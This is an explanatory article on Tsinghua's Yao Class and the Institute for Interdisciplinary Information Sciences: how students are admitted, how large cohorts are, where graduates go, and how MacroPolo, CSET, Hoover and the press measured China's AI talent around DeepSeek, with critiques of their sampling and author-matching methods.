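# Tsinghua's Yao Class and IIIS in Western analyses of China's AI talent

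## What the Yao Class and its institute are

The Yao Class is a small, highly selective undergraduate programme in computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, a theorist who won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, founded it in 2005. His research institute, the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS), runs it. Graduates teach at Stanford and Princeton, and a few started well-known Chinese AI companies. Western think tanks and newspapers cite the class, or Tsinghua as a whole, when they argue about how China trains its best AI researchers and whether it keeps them.

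Those arguments rely on numbers, and the ones for the class are easy to get wrong. A cohort entering today is about three times the size of the one that graduated in 2019, but part of that growth comes only from a change in labeling.

### From Princeton to Beijing

Yao, a native of Shanghai, studied physics in Taiwan and at Harvard, earned a second doctorate in computer science at Illinois, and taught at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley before joining Princeton in 1986, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Welcome to Yao Class*. His prize-winning work was on pseudorandom numbers, cryptography and how much two computers must communicate to solve a problem together. He left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004.

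ifeng's magazine feature *日薪5500元，中国最贵年轻人，挤入一个班* (2026) gives the fullest account of Yao's move to Tsinghua. The physicist Yang Zhenning telephoned Yao in 2004 and asked him to come and train computer scientists, at a time when China had almost no research on algorithms and complexity. Yao gave up a tenured post and sold his American house. He first meant to train doctoral students, but found that undergraduate teaching in China still lagged behind teaching abroad, so he started with undergraduates. Yao gave a shorter, consistent account when he accepted a university award in September 2019. He said he had joined Tsinghua to raise the country's level in computer science and had set up the class as a pilot for undergraduate teaching. The speech appears in Tsinghua IIIS's annual report, *交叉信息研究院年报2019* (2020). Neither account mentions AI; the class was created to improve computer science teaching,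 years before the deep-learning boom.

"Yao Class" is the common nickname for a programme first called the Software Science Experimental Class and renamed the Computer Science Experimental Class in 2009, according to Huxiu's *去年归国的徐梦迪，成了清华姚班班主任* (2026). Yao founded IIIS in 2011, and the institute then added two sister programmes. The first was the Zhi Class, for AI, which the Washington think tank CSET translates as the AI "smart class". A Tsinghua vice-president announced it at the university's open day on 18 May 2019, and IIIS welcomed its first 30 students that August, though some secondary accounts wrongly date it to 2020. A quantum information class followed on 24 May 2021, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *交叉信息院2021年报*.

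In August 2022 Tsinghua merged the three classes into one Yao Class with tracks in computer science, AI and quantum information, all leading to the same degree, according to its guide for applicants, *2024 年清华学堂计算机科学实验班（姚班）报考指南*. A student who would have entered the Zhi Class in 2019 now enters the Yao Class, so Yao Class cohorts from before and after the merger are not directly comparable.

### How students get in

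Most Chinese applicants enter university through the gaokao, the national entrance examination held each June. The Yao Class admits some students this way and selects others before the examination or after they arrive at Tsinghua.

The earliest admission route is through competitions. Pupils who excel in the national science olympiads, above all in programming and mathematics, can win a recommended place at Tsinghua without depending on a gaokao score. The Financial Times calls the high-school streams that prepare pupils for these contests "genius classes". Students admitted this way know months ahead where they are going. In the spring of 2020, nearly 20 of them sat in on Yao's online teaching before enrolling, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *交叉信息研究院年报2020*.

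Other applicants can ask for a place in the class while they apply to the university. Tsinghua University's *2023年清华大学计算机科学实验班（姚班）选拔方案*, the 2023 selection rules, required them to register for the gaokao with physics as a subject and to submit documents. A panel of experts read the documents and invited the best applicants to a test. Those who passed got a place in the class if Tsinghua separately admitted them to the university, by gaokao or by recommendation.

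In late August, just before term, new Tsinghua students from any department can take a written test and an interview to enter the Yao Class. In 2023 these took place from 24 to 26 August, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *交叉信息院 2023 年报*. A few students transfer in later.

Tsinghua IIIS reported that the Yao and Zhi Classes together recruited 93 undergraduates in 2019. Of these, 25 came through competitions, 8 were top gaokao scorers and 8 transferred from other departments. The other 52 came through "round 1.5", which the institute does not explain but which probably means the special selection run alongside ordinary admissions. For 2026, Huxiu reports about 66 students admitted early, through competitions and similar channels, and 24 chosen from new Tsinghua students. Because the two sources use different categories, it is unclear whether the share admitted through competitions has grown.

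Yao Class students are already strong when they arrive. About 27 of the 2026 entrants were among the country's best school programmers. Students this strong would achieve some of their later success at any good university, and no published figure separates the effect of the teaching from that of the selection.

### What they study

Students spend the first two years on foundations and the last two on a speciality, with the specialist courses in English. Tsinghua University's *计算机科学与技术专业（计算机科学实验班）本科培养方案*, the 2023 curriculum, requires 151 credits, including 35 for practical and research work, and makes calculus, linear algebra and abstract algebra compulsory. An older course list from Tsinghua IIIS better reflects Yao's taste. Its twenty core courses include theory of computation, cryptography, game theory and quantum information, and two have machine learning in the title.

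Chen Danqi, a 2012 graduate who now teaches at Princeton, recalled in Tsinghua University's *计算机科学实验班（姚班）人工智能学堂班（智班）报考指南2019* that the theory courses were about as hard as graduate courses abroad and that homework counted for a lot. Lou Tiancheng, from the first intake, recalled using MIT textbooks. Both accounts come from a recruitment brochure, but the course list supports them. Yao, now 80, still teaches undergraduates.

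Yao Class students start research early. By the end of 2023, Tsinghua IIIS had recorded 485 papers that they published as undergraduates, up from 290 four years earlier. A student was the corresponding author or a main contributor on 376 of the 485. In 2023, for example, a third-year student, Zhou Renfei, spent a research term at MIT working with the theorist Virginia Vassilevska Williams on matrix multiplication. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as some power of n, and theorists have spent decades lowering that power. The resulting paper lowered the best known bound from 2.371866 to 2.371552, a tiny change that counts as a result in that field.

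Zhou's term at MIT was part of the programme, which used to offer twelve semester places abroad each year, four each at MIT and Michigan and two each at Aarhus and Waterloo. Tsinghua IIIS's *Yao Class*, the current programme description, promises every student an exchange abroad and a full senior year of research at a leading university or institute. IIIS also hosts visitors. In one week of November 2023, Avi Wigderson of the Institute for Advanced Study and the Turing laureate John Hopcroft both lectured there. A term in a foreign laboratory probably also serves as a long interview for a doctoral place there, which would help explain where so many graduates go next.

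### How large the class is

The Financial Times puts the class at about 30 students a year and its 2019 cohort at 27. The 2026 count in Huxiu, which comes from a WeChat account that follows Tsinghua, is about 90, though this does not necessarily contradict the Financial Times figures.

Tsinghua IIIS counted 366 Yao Class graduates by December 2019. The first class finished in 2008, so the twelve classes through 2019 averaged 30 or 31 people. The next four classes averaged 55, bringing the total to 587 by the end of 2023.

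The newspaper's figure of 27 must refer to students who graduated in 2019, because 55 new students entered the Yao Class that August. Tsinghua IIIS reports 26 graduates for the year in its text, but the percentages in its chart (78, 11 and 11) fit 27 people better.

The Yao Class therefore began growing before the 2022 merger, which accounts for the rest of its growth. In August 2019 the institute took in 85 undergraduates, 55 for the Yao Class and 30 for the Zhi Class. It took in 86 in 2023 and about 90 in 2026. The institute's total intake has hardly changed in seven years, but all of its new undergraduates now join the Yao Class.

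Totals for graduates also vary. Sina's *清华大学姚班20年培养750人，为何能撑起全球AI半壁江山？* (2026) gives about 750, out of nearly 1,200 students ever admitted. The article carries a notice that AI wrote it, and its stated intake of about 30 a year would make 600 students over twenty years, not 1,200, so it shows little more than that the number circulates. In November 2026 ifeng gave more than 840, without a source. Both graduate totals are still plausible. Adding two classes of about 85 to the official 587 gives 757, roughly what the total would have been at the end of 2025, and adding the class of 2026 gives 842. The two figures would then differ by one graduating class. This calculation assumes intakes of about 85 in the years between and includes students of the sister classes. The counter on the Tsinghua IIIS home page shows 360-odd undergraduates trained, which is the total for 2019.

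### Where graduates go

IIIS has not published a full list of its graduates and their later careers. The available records are yearly totals, a partial count of the graduates who became professors, and short biographies of famous graduates.

The most useful total is again from 2019. Tsinghua IIIS reported that of that year's 26 graduates, 20 (77%) went abroad for further study, 3 stayed at Tsinghua to study and 3 took jobs. The share for Tsinghua as a whole is far lower. China Daily (2024), reporting the university's denial of a rumour that 80% of its 2023 bachelor's graduates had gone abroad to study, gave the figure as 15.6%. The years differ and the pandemic fell between them, but the gap is wide enough that neither group's figures are a reliable guide to the other's.

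By the end of 2023, nearly 90% of the Yao Class's 587 graduates had gone on to further study, but Tsinghua IIIS does not say how many stayed in China and how many went abroad. Tsinghua University counts 36 graduates in academic posts and warns that the count is incomplete. Nearly 20 of them work at Chinese universities, a group in which it includes the University of Hong Kong, and the others work at institutions such as Stanford, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon. So about half of the graduates known to hold academic posts are in China, although most of the one class with published destinations went abroad to study.

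Wu Yi's career shows how both can be true. He graduated in 2014, earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 2019, worked at OpenAI and then returned to IIIS as an assistant professor. A table of graduates' first destinations would count him as a loss to China. At the 2019 graduation ceremony, Yao told the class he hoped they would return after their studies.

Company founders are the best-documented group. Three Yao Class students, Yin Qi, Tang Wenbin and Yang Mu, founded the face-recognition company Megvii, in 2011 according to ifeng and in 2012 according to Tsinghua University. Megvii supplied the technology for the face payment that Alibaba's Jack Ma demonstrated in Germany in 2015. Lou Tiancheng took his doctorate at IIIS, worked at Google and Baidu, and at the end of 2016 founded the self-driving company Pony.ai with Peng Jun, Baidu's chief architect. They started it in Silicon Valley, so even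 a founder who studied only in Beijing is hard to assign to one country. Hu Yuanming went to MIT for a doctorate and returned in 2021 to found Taichi Graphics. Shunyu Yao, now chief AI scientist at Tencent, was also in the class. Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot, is often named alongside them, but he studied in Tsinghua's ordinary computer science department, not the Yao Class.

### The terms that the talent studies use

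Analysts have no register to work from, so they usually sample researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. This suits a study of AI but covers only part of the Yao Class. When IIIS promotes its students' conference talks, it first lists FOCS, STOC and SODA, which are theory conferences. A NeurIPS sample would miss Zhou's matrix result, for example, because it appeared at SODA.

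Analysts then sort the authors by undergraduate origin, the country of their first degree, as a proxy for nationality. Every Yao Class graduate therefore counts as Chinese regardless of citizenship, while a Chinese citizen who took a first degree at Berkeley counts as American.

Three different measures describe what happens next:

- Retention in China is the share of all researchers with a Chinese first degree who now work in China.
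- The US stay rate is the share of Chinese-origin researchers who trained or worked in the United States and are still there.
- The return rate is the share of Chinese-origin researchers trained abroad who have gone back to China.

The results can look contradictory even when they are consistent. Suppose 100 researchers take first degrees in China. Forty never leave, and 60 go to the United States for a doctorate, of whom 42 stay, 12 return to China and 6 move to Europe. China's retention rate is then 52% of the original 100, while the US stay rate is 70% and the return rate is 20% of the 60 who left. One writer can correctly report that China keeps most of its talent, and another that the United States keeps most of the Chinese-trained researchers who go there. The six who move to Europe lower the US stay rate without raising China's retention rate.

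IIIS has not published enough to work out any of the three for the Yao Class of 2019. Its figures cover the summer when 26 students graduated, and anyone who left that summer for a doctorate would have needed several years to finish it before they could be counted as returning.

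## Counting China's AI talent before DeepSeek, 2018 to 2024

The best-known counts of NeurIPS authors came from MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its staff looked up where the authors had studied and where they worked, and counted their moves between countries. None of the counts has a separate figure for the Yao Class. The closest finding is that Tsinghua leads the world's universities.

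### From surnames to employers

MacroPolo began with *The Talent*, which looked at papers picked for oral presentation at NeurIPS, roughly 1% of submissions, and at doctoral fellows of Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. Few of the presenters worked at Chinese institutions, though many had studied in China. Nearly half of the 2009 and 2010 fellows, who earned their doctorates at Chinese universities, later worked overseas.

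In May 2019, MacroPolo published a broader study, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts*, which covers the 2018 conference and its 3,824 authors. The researchers picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew 69 of them at random and looked up their education and employers. From this sample they estimated that 955 authors, a quarter of the total, came from China. Of these, 59% worked or studied at American institutions and 33% at Chinese ones. The oral presentations had only 113 authors, so the researchers did not sample them. Ten came from China, and all ten were at American institutions or about to join one.

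The study defined a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, or of their high school when that could be found. It classified employers by the country of their headquarters, so a Tsinghua graduate working for Microsoft in Beijing counted as working for an American institution.

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. That is about right for the share of people with Chinese surnames who came from China, but the split between American and Chinese employers is based on only about 60 people, and its margin is nearer 12 points by a standard calculation. The US stay rate was based on only 14 people who had come from China, attended graduate school in the United States and then moved to a different employer. Eleven worked for American institutions and three for Chinese ones, which MacroPolo reported as a 78% stay rate, with a margin of 22 points.

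### "Growing, and then leaving"

Joy Dantong Ma, MacroPolo's associate director, then extended the count to ten years. Her *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) covers 15,616 NeurIPS authors and estimates that about 2,800 of them took their first degree in China. There were about 100 such authors at the 2009 conference and nearly 1,000 a decade later. Roughly three-quarters of the 2,800 were working outside China, 85% of them in the United States.

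The notes to the article give margins of error of 10% on the total, 19% on the number abroad and 23% on the number in the United States. If these are percentages of each estimate, the number abroad was between about 1,660 and 2,440, or 60% to 88% of the China-educated group. Most had left in either case, but the share who stayed could be anywhere from one in eight to two in five, and the two ends of that range would mean different problems for China.

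MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* presented the result as a brain drain. Ma told the magazine that the "race mentality" made people see a zero-sum game, whereas many Chinese researchers take a doctorate in the United States, start their careers in China and later move back to America. The magazine also linked the biggest jump in authors, between 2017 and 2018, to second-tier universities that opened AI programmes after the national AI strategy of July 2017. This is unlikely, because undergraduates who entered a new programme in autumn 2017 were only in their second year when the 2018 conference met, so most of the additional authors must have started their degrees earlier.

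### The 2020 tracker

Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee wrote the first Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute (2020) launched that June. They sampled from all authors at NeurIPS 2019, regardless of surname. The newsletter item *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline* puts the sample at 675 people, chosen at random. Sheehan and Banerjee recorded each person's first degree, graduate school and current employer.

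The tracker calls these people "top-tier" researchers, approximately the top 20% of the field. The figure seems to come from the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% that year. If so, it is the share of submissions that one conference accepted, which is weak evidence that these people are in the top fifth of all AI researchers.

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) reports the main results. China was the largest source of top-tier researchers, 29% of whom had earned their first degrees there. Of that 29%, 34% were in China and 56% were in the United States. Among those who had finished graduate school in America, 88% had stayed to work there and 10% had gone back to China. Tsinghua led all universities "by a wide margin" in producing undergraduates who went on to top-tier research, but the article does not give the number of Tsinghua graduates among the 675 researchers.

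It gives no margins of error either, though they are easy to estimate. Twenty-nine per cent of 675 is 196 people. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the tracker's China-educated researchers at American institutions and found exactly 100, which suggests a total closer to 180. With either total, the 34% and the 56% each have a margin of about seven points. China had clearly kept only a minority, and more than half were likely in the United States, though that is less certain.

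Sheehan and Zhuang also put the share at Chinese institutions at 37%, compared with the 34% located in China. The figures probably differ because the first is based on employer and the second on where people live.

MacroPolo published the tracker while Washington was debating limits on Chinese students, and used the data to analyze three possible policies. It assumed that everyone who lost a visa would return to the country where they earned their first degree.

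- If all international students lost their visas, the United States would lose more than 60% of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20% of its top-tier researchers.
- If only Chinese students lost them, the United States would lose 32% of its top-tier students, and the number in China would more than triple.
- If everyone from China who studied or worked in America had to leave, the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers. China's number would more than double, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

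The assumption is crude, since some of these people would surely go to Canada or Britain instead, so the figures are best read as upper limits on what China could gain.

A 2021 blog post, *Global AI talent flows*, objected that conference papers probably miss much of the best work inside Chinese technology companies, especially building systems at large scale. It noted that Tsinghua and Peking University were the only Chinese entries on MacroPolo's list of leading institutions, and doubted that they held most of the country's talent. This is a fair objection to using the tracker to measure where good engineers work, but it matters less for measuring where published researchers took their first degrees.

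### The 2022 conference

MacroPolo repeated the exercise for the December 2022 NeurIPS conference, which accepted 2,671 papers, nearly twice as many as in 2019. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of top-tier researchers with Chinese first degrees had risen from 29% to 47%. About 42% of researchers worked outside the country of their first degree, down 13 points from 2019, although the first tracker's figure of 53% for that year would make the fall 11 points. The new tracker gives no sample size or margin of error for its results.

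MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) reported that the Chinese share of the most elite researchers rose from a tenth to 26%, just behind the American 28%. MacroPolo defines this group by oral presentations and puts it at the top 2%. The New York Times also covered the update, in an article available on WRAL TechWire as *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Both articles reported that more Chinese researchers were staying in China.

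Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 study gives no percentage for those who stayed, but the published shares allow a rough estimate.

| Share of top-tier researchers | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| With a Chinese first degree | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| With a Chinese first degree, among those working in the US | 27% | 38% |

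In 2019, 59% of top-tier researchers worked in the United States, and 27% of those had Chinese first degrees, which is 16% of all top-tier researchers. That is 55% of the 29% who had studied in China, close to the 56% that MacroPolo published. The same calculation for 2022 again gives 16% of all top-tier researchers, but only 34% of the China-educated group, which had grown to 47% of the total. At most 60% of that group (28 out of 47) can have worked at Chinese institutions, up from 37%. The growth in the group's share of the world total was therefore outside the United States, mostly in China.

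In the harshest visa scenario, 29% of America's top-tier researchers would have moved to China in 2019, leaving the United States with about 42% of the world total and China with about 28%. The actual shares in 2022 were close to these, although there had been no mass expulsion.

MacroPolo's staff attributed the rise partly to China's new AI degrees. Damien Ma, its managing director, suggested in *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that students who started in 2018 were just graduating in 2022. But the education ministry did not approve the first 35 universities to offer an AI major until March 2019. A student who entered one of those four-year courses that autumn would have graduated in 2023, after the conference, so older computer science and mathematics departments must have trained most of the new authors. Ma was more careful about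 why people stayed, saying that the pandemic had distorted the data and that he would hesitate to draw definite conclusions.

### Where the class appears

The dates of the AI majors come from *AI Education in China and the United States*, in which Peterson, Goode and Gehlhaus (2021) compared how the two countries teach AI from primary school to the doctorate. They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and were mainly interested in the workforce as a whole. By March 2021, China's Ministry of Education had approved AI majors at 345 universities, most of them little known or focused on business.

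Peterson and colleagues worried mainly about uneven quality. Universities were joining an "AI gold rush" and could end up with poor courses, especially in regions short of money and trained teachers. They thought China could repeat its earlier successes in carrying out national plans if it controlled quality everywhere, which they called a tall order. The United States had the opposite problem, with many local experiments and no common standard. Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022), in *China's AI Workforce*, counted 440 universities with the AI major a year later and repeated the concern about lower-tier institutions.

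An elite class of a few dozen students hardly matters to this kind of argument, and the 2021 report covers Tsinghua in a single box. The box goes back to an introductory AI course in 1979 and describes the AI "smart class", or Zhi Class, which Yao was to lead, and his plan to combine AI with subjects from physics to law. It doesn't mention the older Yao Class. Like some other accounts, it misdates the announcement of the Zhi Class to 2020, although its own footnote cites an article from May 2019.

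The class appears once in the report, in a footnote about a high-school textbook that Yao edited. The footnote cites a Chinese article whose headline credits the book to "清华姚班" (Tsinghua's Yao Class). The English translation beside it says only "Tsinghua's", so a reader who doesn't know Chinese could finish the report without learning that the class existed.

Bloomberg took nearly the opposite approach in its July 2022 profile of Yao, reprinted in The Star as *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China’s AI ambitions*. It put the class at the centre, crediting it with a "profound impact" on China's technology pioneers and the country's growing scientific strength. It also introduced Yao as one of the most influential figures in AI. The careers of the Megvii and Pony.ai founders make these claims of influence plausible, but they don't show how the typical graduate fared or how many stayed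 in China.

### Why the counts cannot measure the class

MacroPolo recorded the university where each researcher earned an undergraduate degree. It counted Yao Class graduates under Tsinghua, along with graduates of the university's ordinary computer science department, such as Yang Zhilin of Moonshot. The data therefore don't show how much the Yao Class contributed to Tsinghua's wide lead.

Someone with the original list of names could mark the Yao Class alumni, but there would be too few of them. NeurIPS 2018 had 3,824 authors. If the 2019 conference had at least as many, a random sample of 675 would include at most about one in six. For the sample to include ten alumni, about 60 of the 366 people who had ever graduated from the class would need to have had a paper there that year.

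Suppose the sample contained ten Yao Class graduates, three of whom worked in China. The estimated retention rate would be 30%, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 7% to 65%. In a sample of ten, there is only about a 2.5% chance of finding three or more people in China if the true rate is 7%, and about the same chance of finding three or fewer if it is 65%. The class could therefore be losing nearly all its graduates, keeping most of them, or matching the 34% retention rate for all China-educated researchers.

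Narrowing the margin of error to ten points either way would require about 80 alumni in the sample. At a sampling rate of one in six, more than 450 alumni would need papers at the same conference, which is more than the class had produced by then. Pooling several years of conferences would help, but a list of graduates and their employers would be simpler and would also include those who never publish at NeurIPS.

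MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a follow-up to the 2022 tracker, warned readers about small numbers when the sample was divided by region, because fewer than 35 people in it came from the entire Middle East.

### The archived site and "Version 3.0"

MacroPolo has since closed, after eight years of operation. In a notice on its archived site, including on Damien Ma's staff page, it announced that "no new work will be published henceforth on this site".

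The same web address now has a page headed *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which presents a "Version 3.0" with data from 2024 and 2025. The site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, describes an independent research platform that was "originally founded as a research initiative" and still produces analysis.

The new figures are inconsistent. The share of top researchers educated in China is 38% on the tracker page and 47% on the home page. The tracker page gives 72% as the share of all China-educated researchers who work in the United States, while *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024) applies that figure only to those who leave China. That article reuses the title of Ma's 2019 study and credits MacroPolo as the original publisher, but its text and numbers are different.

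The sample is just as unclear. The tracker page attributes its 4,622 researchers to NeurIPS 2024 in one place and to three conferences in another. Those three conferences accepted 9,087 papers, so a sample covering all of them would have about one researcher for every two papers, although AI papers usually have several authors. *AI Research Talent Data*, also on the site, gives a total of more than 15,000 researchers and attributes the 4,622 to NeurIPS alone. The page now titled *Methodology* is a few short paragraphs with no sample size or margin of error.

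Version 3.0 also contradicts the original tracker. It reports that China's retention fell from 16% in 2019 to 11%, but MacroPolo's published figure for 2019 was 34%, and its last update found more Chinese researchers staying at home. With this many conflicts, Version 3.0 is not usable as evidence about Chinese talent. A citation of "MacroPolo" that gives 11% or 16% for retention probably comes from the new pages.

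## Press and think-tank accounts after DeepSeek, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and American technology shares fell. *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) quotes an interview from before the release in which the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the team behind an earlier model, V2, included nobody who had come back from overseas. Western writers had mostly asked why China lost the researchers it educated, but after R1 they asked how it had trained so many good ones at home, and several looked to Tsinghua for the answer.

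### Tsinghua in the press

The first reports focused on how young DeepSeek's staff were. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* that the company preferred new graduates and people early in their careers. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) described a young staff of graduates and current students from leading Chinese universities.

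The New York Times was more sceptical in February 2025. Its account implied that before 2025 China had plenty of trained people but few companies that used them well. It called Tsinghua and Peking University world-class and noted that many DeepSeek employees had studied there, but it did not mention the Yao Class. It gave more attention to the grinding corporate culture that graduates face and to the Communist Party's past crackdowns on technology firms. DeepSeek had avoided much of this by keeping a low profile and funding itself from the profits of Liang's hedge fund.

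A year later, in the Financial Times article *China's genius plan to win the AI race is already paying off*, Zijing Wu (2026) called school-level genius classes "a big part of the answer" to how DeepSeek caught up, and presented the Yao Class as one of their most prominent university counterparts. Of the 27 students in its 2019 cohort, 24 had gold medals and three had come top of their province in the gaokao. The article also repeats Yao's 2018 remark that his students were now better than those at the top American universities. Yao is not a neutral judge of his own students, and the article offers no independent measure.

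In July, The Wire China (2026) presented Tsinghua as one of the main drivers of China's AI talent boom. The article opened with the chemist Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate who had just left Berkeley to lead a new institute at Tsinghua. A photo caption called the Yao Class "AI-focused", but AI is only one of its three tracks.

The Wall Street Journal's *The Brains Who Powered China’s Surprising AI Leap* (August 2026), which the Hindustan Times and the Greek outlet To Vima reprinted, says even less about the class. It has one sentence on the class's founding and mentions that one founder of a Shanghai AI company came from it. Most of the article is about the laboratory of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who stayed at the university after earning his doctorate there. Tang's group tested ideas until three in the morning, published constantly and in 2019 spun out the company now called Z.AI. Yang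 Zhilin of Moonshot worked on machine learning with Tang as a student.

The Yao Class matters a great deal if the Financial Times is right that early selection was decisive, but less if research laboratories were, because so many of its graduates take their doctorates elsewhere. Liang doesn't seem to think people are the bottleneck. According to The Wall Street Journal, he said at a company meeting in May 2026 that the most critical gap with American companies was in chips.

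### Hoover's count of DeepSeek authors

The most detailed numbers come from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, took the author lists of five DeepSeek papers, ending with R1, and looked up the names in OpenAlex, a free database that builds author profiles from published papers. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 people listed and affiliations for 201.

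Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Most of the 49 ended up in China. Zegart and Johnston concluded that American universities were serving as stepping stones for researchers who then strengthened China's AI industry.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has the most researchers, with 53, followed by Peking University with 21 and Tsinghua with 16. But the Academy's figure includes 153 affiliated institutions, and only 18 researchers were at the Academy itself. The counts also include affiliations from any point in a researcher's career. Someone who took a first degree at Tsinghua but first published elsewhere would probably be missing from Tsinghua's count, so the 16 can't be compared with MacroPolo's finding that Tsinghua led in first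 degrees.

The Hoover Institution (2026) updated the study in June with two more papers, which brought the total to seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Eighty authors had an American affiliation. The published summary includes no new figure for Tsinghua.

The finding about returning is close to circular, because everyone in the sample had worked on a model for a Chinese company. A Chinese researcher who took a doctorate in California and stayed at Google could not be in the sample. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers finish graduate school in America and, as in MacroPolo's 2019 data, 88 stay and 10 go home. A study of DeepSeek's staff could include only the 10, so it would find that everyone had returned to China, apart from the occasional person who later left again. Zegart and Johnston nonetheless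 cited the pattern as a reason to doubt that the world's best researchers still want to study and stay in the United States. Their data support a narrower claim, that DeepSeek did not need many people with foreign training.

### Same name, different person

Chinese names lose their characters and tones in the Latin alphabet, so many people share a spelling. When OpenAlex merges two people with the same spelling, the resulting profile contains both careers. This seems to have happened often in the Hoover data, which lists Pfizer, the MD Anderson Cancer Center and Boston Children's Hospital among the American affiliations of DeepSeek's authors and marks the last as current.

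Some of the careers can be checked. The table uses Allen's biographical research; two 2026 profiles by the research group Tech Buzz China, *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* and *SHAO Zhihong (邵智宏)*; and *Junxiao Song*, a page on the website of Song's doctoral supervisor.

| Researcher | In Hoover's data | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Repeated moves between China and the United States | Both degrees from Zhejiang University | Allen |
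| Xie Zhenda | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | Studied only in China | Allen |
| Guo Daya | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft Research in Britain | Both degrees from Sun Yat-sen University, the doctorate jointly with Microsoft Research Asia | Tech Buzz China |
| Shao Zhihong | University of Michigan | First degree from Beihang, doctorate from Tsinghua | Tech Buzz China |
| Song Junxiao | A connection to South Korea | Doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | *Junxiao Song* |

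Guo and Shao may have made short visits that their profiles leave out. That explanation doesn't fit Xie, whom Zegart and Johnston list among the most influential researchers with long American careers. Optica is the American optics society, so the profile probably includes a physicist of the same name. Zegart and Johnston counted eight people with American affiliations in their 31-member "Key Team", the authors who worked on all five papers. Four of the eight are in the table.

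Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that its precision was not high in any region, meaning that profiles often included other people's papers. The name Zhiguo Zhang was linked to three unrelated sets of institutions. The problem persisted in May 2026, when Augustyn (2026), in *Significant errors in author information*, told OpenAlex's user forum about a profile that apparently combined a metals researcher with a biomedical one.

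Merging adds foreign addresses to a profile, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China is probably above 55%, and the share with American experience is probably below 24%. Splitting a scholar's record across several profiles could instead hide a stay abroad, and Zhao and Chen found such splits for 87 of their 900 Chinese scholars. But the examples in the table all overstate foreign experience, so the main finding about home-grown talent probably holds.

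The findings about seniority are more doubtful. Zegart and Johnston used citations to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all", contrary to early press reports. They also found that authors with American affiliations were the most accomplished, with a median of 565 citations against 249 for the whole group. Merged profiles could produce both results on their own, because a profile that combines two people has more citations and more affiliations.

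The update again reports a Key Team of 31, now defined as the people on all seven papers. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five, but some of their figures changed. In 2025, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, and in 2026 ten did. The update also gives their earlier median citation count as "roughly 700", while the original report gave 501. A few may have published from abroad in the meantime, which could explain the change in affiliations but not the change in the older citation figure. Revised OpenAlex profiles could explain both. The matching seems to have drawn no published criticism, and Johnston and Zegart do not discuss it in their summary.

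Allen avoided the problem by searching for people by hand, which meant a much smaller sample of 31 core contributors and people who had left the company. Allen found where 22 of them had studied. Every core contributor to R1 among those 22 had studied only in China, and just two people in the sample had foreign doctorates, from Monash in Australia and the University of Texas. Peking University awarded four of the 18 first degrees and nine of the 23 graduate degrees in Allen's table. Tsinghua awarded four of the graduate degrees and none of the first degrees.

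### Yao Class graduates at DeepSeek

Chinese-language reports name two Yao Class graduates at DeepSeek, Wu Zuofan and Ren Zhizhou. According to a November 2026 ifeng article, both work on getting models to solve mathematical problems and were one and two years below Shunyu Yao, who entered the class in 2015. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *從OpenAI、DeepSeek到AI 北京清華「姚班」專出頂尖人才* (2026) calls Wu a core author of R1.

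DeepSeek's papers fit these reports. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which presents a model that writes computer-checkable mathematical proofs, lists "Z.Z. Ren" as first author and also includes a "Z.F. Wu". In his personal publication list, *Zhihong Shao 邵智宏*, Shao gives the full name of a co-author on a DeepSeek paper as Zhizhou Ren. For Wu, the evidence that the initials belong to the Yao Class graduate comes from press reports.

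Because of those initials, a careful search can find no Yao Class graduates even when there was at least one. If Wu was a core contributor to R1, he belonged in Allen's sample, yet Allen found nobody with a first degree from Tsinghua. Allen must have been unable to trace him.

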